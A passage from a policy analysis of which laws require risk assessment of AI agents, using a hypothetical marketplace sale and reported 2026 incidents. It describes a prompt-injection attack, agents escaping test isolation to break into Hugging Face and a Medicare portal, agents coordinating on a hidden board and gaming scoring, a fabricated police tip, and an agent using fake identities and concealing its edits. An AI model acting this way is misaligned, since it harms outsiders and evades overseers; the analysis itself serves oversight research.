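Congress has considered several ways to extend these protections, but Loeb & Loeb's account from the end of June 2026 suggests they are struggling to pass. The Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, known as COPPA 2.0, would extend COPPA-style protections to everyone under 17. The Senate passed it unanimously on 5 March, but it then stalled in the House of Representatives. It would cover Anna's 15-year-old nephew if he used an agent, but it would protect only his data, not his money.

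The Kids Online Safety Act is broader. It would protect minors from online harms, require private default settings and restrict the sharing of their personal information. The Senate version had more than 75 co-sponsors but stalled in committee. The House put its version into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which it passed on 29 June.

Three bills deal specifically with chatbots: the SAFE BOTs Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the GUARD Act. None had made significant progress. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and ban them from offering AI companions to minors. Age verification would help with Mia's sign-up, because the provider could no longer claim not to know that she was ten. The ban would help less, since an assistant that fills in forms and makes payments isn't necessarily a companion.

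## Who must assess the risk when the agent and the website belong to different companies?

If Anna uses one company's agent to sell her bicycle on another company's marketplace, any duty to assess the risk usually falls on the marketplace, even though the agent provider controls how the agent behaves. The DSA requires a designated marketplace to consider "automated exploitation" of its service in its risk assessment, and the UK Act counts an outside agent as a user of the site it visits. COPPA can treat both companies as operators, but only for children's data.

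### One message, three companies

Suppose Anna's agent works inside her web browser and runs on a model supplied by another company. She asks it to sell the bicycle. Someone posing as a buyer sends a photograph containing a hidden instruction for the agent to send Anna's home address to a second account.

This trick is called prompt injection. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that a model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as a single stream of input, so it doesn't reliably distinguish Anna's instructions from a stranger's. The address then leaves Anna's browser in five steps:

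1. Anna types her request, and the agent provider's software receives it.
2. The browser opens the buyer's message on the marketplace. It uses Anna's cookies, the small files that keep her logged in, so the marketplace sees a visit from her account.
3. The software sends the page and Anna's request to the provider's servers, which pass them to the model supplier.
4. The model returns the next step, which is to send the address.
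5. The browser fills in the marketplace's message box and clicks "send".

| Company | What it can see | What it can log | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Anna's request, the pages the agent reads and each step it takes | The whole task, across every website | The message, by making the agent ask Anna first |
| Model supplier | The text and images sent to its model | Requests and replies, perhaps without Anna's name | The bad reply, by training the model to resist such tricks |
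| Host site | Both accounts, their messages and any complaints | Activity on its own site | The message or the second account |

The model supplier sees nothing if the agent provider runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers.

Only the marketplace could notice that the second account had collected addresses from 200 other sellers, and only the two AI companies could notice that Anna never asked the agent to write to that account. Either fact would be a good reason to hold the message back.

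### What a website can tell about its visitor

A browser identifies itself to a website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Comet, an AI browser made by the start-up Perplexity, uses the same string as Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork gives an innocent explanation: many websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers copy popular ones. Chrome's string still includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" for the same reason.

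That explains why Comet resembles Chrome when a person is using it, but it is a weaker reason for not indicating when the agent takes over, which is what Amazon wanted to know.

There is also little to gain from having an agent identify itself. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms restrict agents to the public parts of the site and require them to identify themselves. An agent that follows both rules can't buy anything through a customer's account.

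Websites can look for other clues, such as the speed and pattern of clicks. Amazon did detect Comet, so copying Chrome's string doesn't guarantee that an agent will go unnoticed. But an agent that works at a human pace, on Anna's own computer and in her own account, leaves few clues in a single sale.

A cryptographic signature would be harder to fake than a line of text. The agent provider would publish a key, the agent would sign its requests, and the marketplace would check the signatures against the key. This would prove whose agent was visiting, so the marketplace could count complaints for each agent or ask for confirmation before large sales. The signature wouldn't show what Anna had asked for, and an agent without one would still look like a person.

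### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity on 31 October 2025 that it had detected the agent in its store in early August, had asked Perplexity to identify it, and had put up a technical barrier when Perplexity refused. Amazon's complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the agent's user-agent string.

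Perplexity framed the dispute as about customers' freedom to choose an assistant. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Perplexity as saying that Amazon passwords stay on the user's device and that Amazon is more interested in showing people advertisements.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

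The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction and then cancelled it on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) explained that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return. For the technical details, the court quoted McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), who wrote in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* that Perplexity's servers "never directly access Amazon's servers". The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

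The narrow ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, and whether more control over the Assistant would change the result. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns AI companies that the outcome depended on how Comet is built, and that an agent contacting a website directly from its provider's servers might be treated differently. Two agents sending the same message from Anna's account could therefore have different legal positions because their software runs in different places.

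Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relying on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

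The appeals court had said that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, an approach with some precedent. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ with the CFAA but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. However, terms are easiest to enforce against the person who accepted them, who in Anna's sale is Anna herself.

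The lawsuit is about who may access a website, not who must assess an agent's risks, but its evidence shows how hard it is for a host site to assess them. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. The court found this too weak and abstract to show a threat of lasting harm to Amazon's business. Perplexity said Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce the security risks he described. Only one of his examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

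A risk assessment requires less proof than an injunction, and Amazon could learn more by counting returned orders. Even so, if Amazon found it difficult to examine another company's agent, a small marketplace would struggle to do it.

### Are agents just another kind of bot?

Host sites have dealt with automated accounts for years, and they can measure what a bot does without knowing how it works. A marketplace can count fake reviews, cancelled sales and complaints whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent caused them. It can also observe agents from every maker, including free software with no company behind it. Because sales and messages pass through its systems, it can delay any that look suspicious.

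This argument works well for harm in bulk, such as a thousand fake reviews from new accounts, which are easy to notice. But Anna's agent sends one message from an account she has used for years, so the marketplace may recognise the problem only after many sellers have lost money or given away their addresses.

Host sites may also have commercial reasons to call outside agents dangerous. Amazon complains that Comet denies customers its personalised shopping experience, and Educated Guesswork points out that this experience includes products that sellers pay Amazon to promote. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025. Its security concerns may still be valid, but its assessment of a rival's agent would need an independent check.

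The opposing view is that only the agent provider can test an agent's behaviour before release. The provider can run it through thousands of simulated sales, including some with dishonest buyers, and fix a fault once for all websites. The marketplace can't do this because it first encounters the agent when a customer logs in.

A second dispute supports this view. On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its store. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Constantin writes that one of Amazon's objections is that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it keeps them in secure storage. Both statements could be true,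 since software can use a stored password without showing it to the model. Meta can inspect the system to see how Muse handles passwords, but Amazon can't tell by watching its own website.

But testing before release can't cover everything. The provider doesn't control what strangers post on the marketplace, and according to Educated Guesswork, nobody yet has a complete defence against prompt injection. Either the site or the browser could scan for hidden instructions, but the site can remove a malicious photograph for every visitor, including those whose agents have poor protection.

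The agent provider is therefore the right company to test how the agent behaves, and the host site is the right one to monitor its own pages. The three laws assign much more of this work to host sites than to agent providers, so their coverage is best once the agent is already in use.

### Two sensible agents, one absurd price

Some harms would go undetected even if every agent provider tested its product carefully. Suppose two bicycle shops use pricing agents from different makers. One agent sets its price at 99% of its rival's to undercut it. The other charges 25% more than its rival because its shop has excellent reviews.

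Each maker tests its agent against a competitor that charges a fixed 400 euros. The cheaper shop's agent sets its price 1% below the competitor's, at 396 euros, and the other shop's agent sets its price 25% above, at 500 euros. Both pass. When the two agents compete with each other, each bases its price on the other's last price, so one full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or 1.2375. After ten rounds, the more expensive shop's 400-euro bicycle costs about 3,370 euros.

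Neither agent has malfunctioned, and neither maker could have found the problem by testing only its own product. A marketplace that hosted both shops would at least see both prices rising, but if the shops sold on different websites, each website's operator would see only one of the prices.

Mistakes can also add up along a chain of agents. A sale might pass through five companies' agents, which write the listing, value the bicycle, negotiate, arrange delivery and handle refunds. If each agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of sales, independently of the others, about 4.9% of sales will contain at least one, even though every company can truthfully report an error rate of 1%.

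The DRCF describes the same problem more generally, warning that errors can cascade through systems of several agents and that limited transparency makes it harder to establish who is responsible. It adds that agents might develop hidden ways of communicating to pursue shared goals, which might not appear in either company's logs. Its paper is a foresight exercise, so it gives a reason to look for these harms but doesn't measure how common they are.

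Price spirals are easy to spot because the prices become absurd. A steady 10% increase across a whole market would cost buyers more in total but be much harder to notice. To detect it, someone would have to test the agents together before release or combine data from several companies afterwards, and an assessment of one service doesn't normally include either.

### Ways to share the work

Nannini and colleagues argue that the agent provider's basic task under EU law is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For Anna's agent, the inventory would include sending messages and disclosing addresses. It would also list buyers among the people affected, although they never chose to use the agent.

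They also recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the model. An ordinary program could block the agent from sending Anna's address to anyone except the confirmed buyer, whatever the model generated after processing the photograph. This would stop the attack even if the model failed to detect it.

An inventory would help the marketplace only if the provider shared it, perhaps in a short version that lists the actions its agent can take and which of them need the user's approval. The marketplace could report complaints and attempted attacks to the provider, which could use them to improve its tests. Both companies would have to limit the personal data they exchanged.

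For harm involving several agents, the DRCF suggests mapping the systems and possibly using "transparency agents" to help establish who is responsible. It also wants clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person to approve an action. The thresholds are easier to introduce because one provider can set them for its own product. Mapping requires information from every company in the chain, and none of the three laws allows a marketplace to demand it from an outside agent provider.

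An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg, in remarks that Constantin quotes, that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a company's decision not to take part, much as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Under this approach, a website could admit an agent only if the agent's provider shared test results and accepted responsibility for certain mistakes.

The comparison with delivery apps leaves out the customer's interests. Educated Guesswork argues that a browser should serve its user, who may prefer an agent that ignores paid placements. Private agreements would also favour large companies. Amazon can survive excluding Meta, but a small marketplace that needs the sales may have to accept whatever agents its customers use.

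A legal duty on both companies would depend less on bargaining power. The provider would test the agent and keep records of its actions, and the host site would watch for patterns on its own pages. A regulator could require both to hand over their findings, and could ask for joint tests when many agents serve the same market. This would still leave out free software that Anna runs on her laptop, where the host site may be the only business with a duty to assess the risk.

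## What would the three laws have required in real agent incidents?

In June and July 2026, AI agents broke into an Australian government portal and a platform for sharing AI models, sent a false tip to a murder investigation, and tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Companies and researchers were testing or training these agents, so no customer had asked for any of it. In a fifth incident, from 2025, a consumer product bought groceries without asking.

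Most of these incidents happened outside the EU and the UK, and some happened outside the United States. For incidents outside a law's jurisdiction, this section describes what the law would have required if the same thing had happened within it, under the rules in force in December 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes Hugging Face as a digital library and platform for AI researchers. Users upload models and datasets to the platform for others to download.

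In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it didn't intend to release. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but OpenAI reports that they got online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, and broke into parts of the platform between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. The breach affected Hugging Face and the users whose login details the agents misused, but not OpenAI's own customers.

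The agents had also turned an internal store of software packages into a message board. One early note, from 12 May, read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By July they had a system for categorising messages, sharing tools and resolving conflicts. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that groups of agents spent days working out how to trick the test's scoring system. One agent posted the login details of 14 Hugging Face users on the board.

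The DSA would not have required OpenAI to assess any of this, because OpenAI wasn't offering these agents to anyone. ChatGPT's later designation covers that product, not every model OpenAI trains. The UK Act also applies only to services with users.

Hugging Face, by contrast, appears to be an online platform in the EU and a user-to-user service in the UK, because its users publish material for others. The Commission hasn't designated it as a very large online platform, so it doesn't have to assess systemic risks. If it were designated, it would have to consider attacks by outsiders' agents, at least where those attacks endangered users' personal data. The code theft would be harder to include because it is mainly a business loss.

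In the UK, Hugging Face would have to carry out an illegal content risk assessment whatever its size, and the agents would probably count as its users. But hacking isn't a priority offence, so Hugging Face could do this carefully without considering a break-in like this one. It has strong commercial reasons to secure its servers anyway.

The message board falls outside both laws. It was inside OpenAI's own systems, had no human users and published nothing to the public. Only OpenAI was in a position to notice that the agents were cooperating.

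An internal OpenAI team saw activity on the board around 26 May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to it again, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't grasped how significant the messages were. None of the three laws requires a company to reassess a test when agents show a new ability. Such a duty would have required someone at OpenAI to consider in May whom the agents might harm.

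### Two government websites with no duty to assess

The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia police site fit the laws' definitions even less well than Hugging Face does.

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried to obtain non-public data from the country's health statistics institute. When that failed, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time.

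OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, other personal information or credentials, or deleted data. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The known harm is therefore the intrusion itself, the loss of some non-public government data and the cost of the response. The incident may also count as disclosure, depending on what the non-public data was.

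Services Australia learned of the break-in only because OpenAI reported it, almost 12 weeks later. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it the next afternoon. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

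*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes the Philadelphia incident, which was much less technical. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website about unsolved killings. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the website contained no description of the killer.

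Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Nannini and colleagues' inventory of an agent's external actions could have exposed this gap, because submitting a form is one of the most common ways to change something on a website.

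The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The headline of Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that the "cases involve real victims, grieving families". The practical harm was small, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or pointed them towards an innocent person.

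Neither website's operator would have had to assess the risk under the EU or UK Act. The Medicare portal publishes the government's own statistics, and the police form sends a tip to the police without showing it to other visitors. The websites don't spread users' content or search other websites, and the UK Act separately exempts many services that public authorities run.

Neither the companies nor the sites on which their agents acted had a duty to assess the risk, because the companies were running internal tests and the sites were outside the laws too. That is worse than Anna's sale, in which the marketplace would usually have to assess at least some of the risks from her agent.

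The tip to the police was at most a borderline case of publishing, because only the police could read it. The result could have been different if Haiku had posted the same false recollection as a comment under a police appeal on Facebook. The DSA already requires Meta to assess the risk of automated false posts where they could affect a listed risk, such as public security. In the UK, Meta would also have to consider whether such posts amount to an offence, a difficult question if the only people involved had asked a model to try out example tasks.

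### Fake accounts on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident in July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and disabling the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

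In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) calls the incident serious but says it caused no real-world harm. That seems right if harm means a successful attack. But the people the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in a test, and at least one of them had to spend time resisting it.

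Applying the Online Safety Act is less hypothetical here because the test took place in the UK. GitHub's users can see one another's code and comments, so it appears to be a user-to-user service and has to consider illegal material that outside agents post there. AISI had no equivalent duty because it was running research, not offering the agent to the public. Anthropic, which supplied the model, had no equivalent duty either.

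It is harder to say whether the malicious code was illegal content. Supplying hacking tools can be a crime, and even a non-priority offence can make content illegal if the intended victims are individuals. GitHub's assessment should therefore probably cover malicious code aimed at its users, though it needn't cover every attack on a company's servers.

Intent makes it hard to say whether the code was illegal content. A GitHub moderator who saw several accounts pushing malicious code could reasonably infer that a criminal was behind them. But AISI controlled the agent, and its researchers had never told it to deceive anyone. Once GitHub learned this, the code might no longer have counted as illegal content, even though it was no safer, as with Anna's carbon-fibre listing. GitHub didn't have to settle whether the code was illegal, because it confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke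 its terms of service and worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind.

The agents in this case also coordinated. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Unlike Hugging Face in the OpenAI case, GitHub could have seen these messages on its own site. But an invitation to cooperate isn't illegal in itself, and the UK assessment gives GitHub little reason to look for one unless it could help someone commit a crime.

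The DSA's wording fits the fake accounts better, because a set of invented programmers is a good example of the "inauthentic use" in Article 34(2). AISI didn't intend to manipulate anyone, but a platform assesses types of behaviour and can't know in advance which fake accounts belong to researchers. However, the Commission hasn't designated GitHub, so the duty doesn't apply to it.

### An expensive dozen eggs

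Of the five incidents, only the wrong purchase involved a customer using a product. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, reported that he had asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator ordered a dozen for about $31, including delivery and other charges, without asking him first, although OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before buying anything.

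Fowler lost little money, and one grocery bill isn't a systemic risk. But if ChatGPT did the same today to one in every thousand EU users who asked about prices, it would be a good example of a consumer-protection risk. OpenAI might have to assess that risk, depending on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, which is unsettled. The case for including the order would be fairly strong because the agent bought something it had found through a search.

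The UK Act would be less useful. The sale of the eggs was honest and lawful, so OpenAI wouldn't have to assess it, whether Operator counted as a search service or a user-to-user service. The delivery company would have no reason to include the order in an illegal-content assessment either, because it saw an ordinary purchase from a customer's account.

The $31 order comes closer to triggering an EU duty on the agent's provider than the far more serious break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare do, because OpenAI was offering Operator to the public, while the agents in the break-ins had no customers.

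### The five incidents compared

COPPA would not have applied to any of these incidents. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an agent collected personal information from a child, and the Rule covers only information collected that way. Even if the Medicare agent had reached children's health records, it would have taken them from a government server rather than from the children. The portal isn't a commercial service either. If an agent broke into a commercial website that held children's data, the duty to assess security risks would fall on the website's operator, not on the agent's developer.

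| Incident and harm | DSA | UK Act | COPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: intrusion, coordination and disclosure | No assessment: OpenAI was running a test, and Hugging Face isn't designated | Hugging Face must assess its service, but hacking isn't a priority offence | Not covered: the agents collected nothing from a child |
| Medicare portal: intrusion, possibly disclosure | No assessment: the agent was internal, and the portal publishes the government's own data | No assessment: the portal doesn't let users see one another's content | Not covered: the portal isn't a commercial service |
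| Philadelphia police: publishing, at most | No assessment: the agent was in a test, and the form publishes nothing | No assessment: other users can't see the tip | Not covered: the model invented the tip, so no child supplied any data |
| GitHub: publishing and coordination | No assessment: GitHub isn't designated, though fake accounts fit Article 34 well | GitHub must consider illegal uploads, but intent is hard to establish | Not covered: the targets were software developers, not a service's child users |
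| Eggs: transaction | Unclear: OpenAI's duty depends on whether ChatGPT's designation covers purchases | No assessment of the purchase: it was lawful and isn't search content | Not covered: the customer was an adult |

A host site has an assessment duty in two of the fifteen cells, and in both the duty covers little of what went wrong. The company or institute running the agent does not clearly have one in any cell.

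### Why testing and internal use fall outside

All three laws start with a service and its users. In a test, there may be no user, only a researcher who sets a task and software that tries to complete it. The people harmed are outsiders, such as an open-source maintainer or the staff of a government agency. They can be at risk months before the developer has a product to classify under these laws.

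The laws do affect testing indirectly. If OpenAI had to assess a similar agent before adding it to ChatGPT in the EU, the Hugging Face break-in would be important evidence. But the assessment would cover the harm the agent might do after its release, not during the next test. A prototype that never reaches the public would not need an assessment.

There are reasons to treat tests differently from products. AISI gave its agents internet access and disabled the filters to learn what a capable attacker could do with the models. More restricted tests might make a dangerous model look harmless. If every experiment required the same paperwork as a designated platform, developers might run fewer and discover problems only after release.

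This is a good argument against requiring DSA-style annual reports and audits for laboratory tests, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to consider outsiders before connecting an agent to the live internet. AISI now plans to require an active justification for internet access and to monitor tests as they run. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. Both organisations evidently think they can keep testing under stricter controls, but they adopted those controls voluntarily and only after their agents had targeted or contacted real people.

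Tests can also be more dangerous to outsiders than finished products. OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If so, the public is better protected from ChatGPT, whose risks OpenAI must now assess, than from OpenAI's experiments, for which these laws require no risk assessment.

It is hard to tell how often such incidents happen. Anthropic disclosed four others in cybersecurity evaluations where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The company used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan and found no further cases as serious. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst, ideally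 with independent researchers.

AISI's figure of 10 runs out of 122 is not a failure rate for consumer agents, because the filters were off and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, since in some runs the agent went beyond its task even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

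Host sites sometimes catch what developers miss, but they can't be relied on to do so. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. The GitHub maintainer stopped the malicious code by reading it carefully. But Services Australia didn't know about the Medicare break-in until OpenAI's email.

The UK's planned rules for AI services may not change this, because they concern user-facing services and an agent in a laboratory has no users. The same problem arises when a company uses an unreleased agent internally for ordinary work. If employees use the agent to research a market or manage suppliers, it may visit the same websites as a public product. An invitation-only trial with outside customers would be harder to call internal, but none of the three laws was written with these stages of AI development in mind.

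The existing duties would leave gaps even if they covered tests. An ordinary ChatGPT user might ask for research on medical spending. Suppose the Medicare incident had happened to a European portal during such a request. Under the DSA, OpenAI could be expected to consider the risk if the designation covered the agent, but because no personal data was taken, it would have to connect the break-in to public security or another listed interest. In the UK, if ChatGPT counted only as a search service, OpenAI wouldn't have to assess the risk that its agent would break into a government portal to find the answer.

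## Do other laws cover the agent harms that these three miss?

A company that leaves its agent's hacking and bad purchases out of a platform risk assessment must still obey other laws. Hacking is a crime, consumer law protects shoppers, and data protection law protects home addresses. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists five laws that can apply to an agent, depending on what it does, where it operates and who uses it. One could therefore object that platform law doesn't need to reach agents.

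The objection is much stronger for some harms than for others. It also mixes laws that require a company to look for risks before anyone is harmed, as the DSA does, with laws that let a victim or a regulator take the company to court afterwards.

### Break-ins and loss of control

The EU's AI Act is most useful where platform law is weakest, because it ties systemic risk to how capable a model is, whether or not the model belongs to a search engine or a platform. The definition in Article 3(65), which CMPF quotes, covers significant effects on public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

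The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must consider what a model can do, what it tends to do and which tools it can use. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy Article 55 in some other way.

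The break-in at Hugging Face fits these categories far better than the DSA's. Agents that share tools, get around their isolation and attack another company are evidence of both cyberattack and loss-of-control risks. But CMPF notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the research prototype in that test would have been outside the Act. But a developer has to keep assessing a model it already sells in the EU, and could hardly ignore what the same model did in a test.

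Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act also regulates the model and the agent separately. The model's developer has the systemic-risk duties, if the model is advanced enough. The agent provider has heavy duties only if the agent is "high-risk", which depends mainly on the field it works in, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Selling bicycles isn't one of those fields, so Anna's agent provider would mainly have to make sure that buyers know they are dealing with an AI system, even if the agent could guess their passwords.

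In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules but kept the systemic-risk duties. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The later dates in the table come from ComplexDiscovery (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
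| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models, including systemic-risk duties |
| 2 August 2026 | Full enforcement by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator; machine-readable marking of output from new generative systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The same marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
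| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Nannini and colleagues doubt that the high-risk rules will work smoothly for agents even then. An agent can change its behaviour after release as it builds up memory and adapts to results. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace these changes. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They also cite a warning from The Future Society, a policy group, that the technical standards being drafted "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

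US state laws come closer to regulating what happens inside AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover developers' internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. None of the three platform laws has a similar requirement. The risks listed in the Act include a model acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This wording largely avoids the question in UK law of whose intentions count when a machine acts.

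But a catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal fell far below that threshold. A developer could reasonably treat them as warnings of something worse, but the law doesn't require it to consider small break-ins for their own sake.

New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bicycle shop that builds an agent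 on a model it bought has no duties under any of these laws.

The UK is addressing intrusion by protecting potential victims. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how the Bill could deal better with AI cyber risks and loss of control, for example through reports of near misses. Narayan also announced plans for a government response when agents cause serious harm. A week later the government tabled an amendment, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

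Critics of the amendment think it reaches too far. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a broad discretion, backed by sanctions, to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the Bill. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. Smith also cites research that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

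That reach would be useful for agents because it would put duties on a company that can change how the model behaves. But it depends on a connection with an essential service, so the Bill would help a hospital but probably not the buyer whose email account Anna's agent entered.

### Bad purchases and lost money

When Anna's agent sells her 400-euro bicycle for 40 euros, contract law determines whether the sale is valid. A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, treats an automated system's actions as those of the person using it. However, the buyer can't rely on the sale if Anna couldn't reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that she didn't. A price of 40 euros might well alert a buyer to this, but a price of 340 euros wouldn't. The model law has no legal force until a country adopts it.

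Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a simpler version of the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A program had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange had reversed the trades. The court held that the exchange had no right to do so. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, it looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but an AI agent chooses its own steps, so its programmer may never have thought about the transaction in question.

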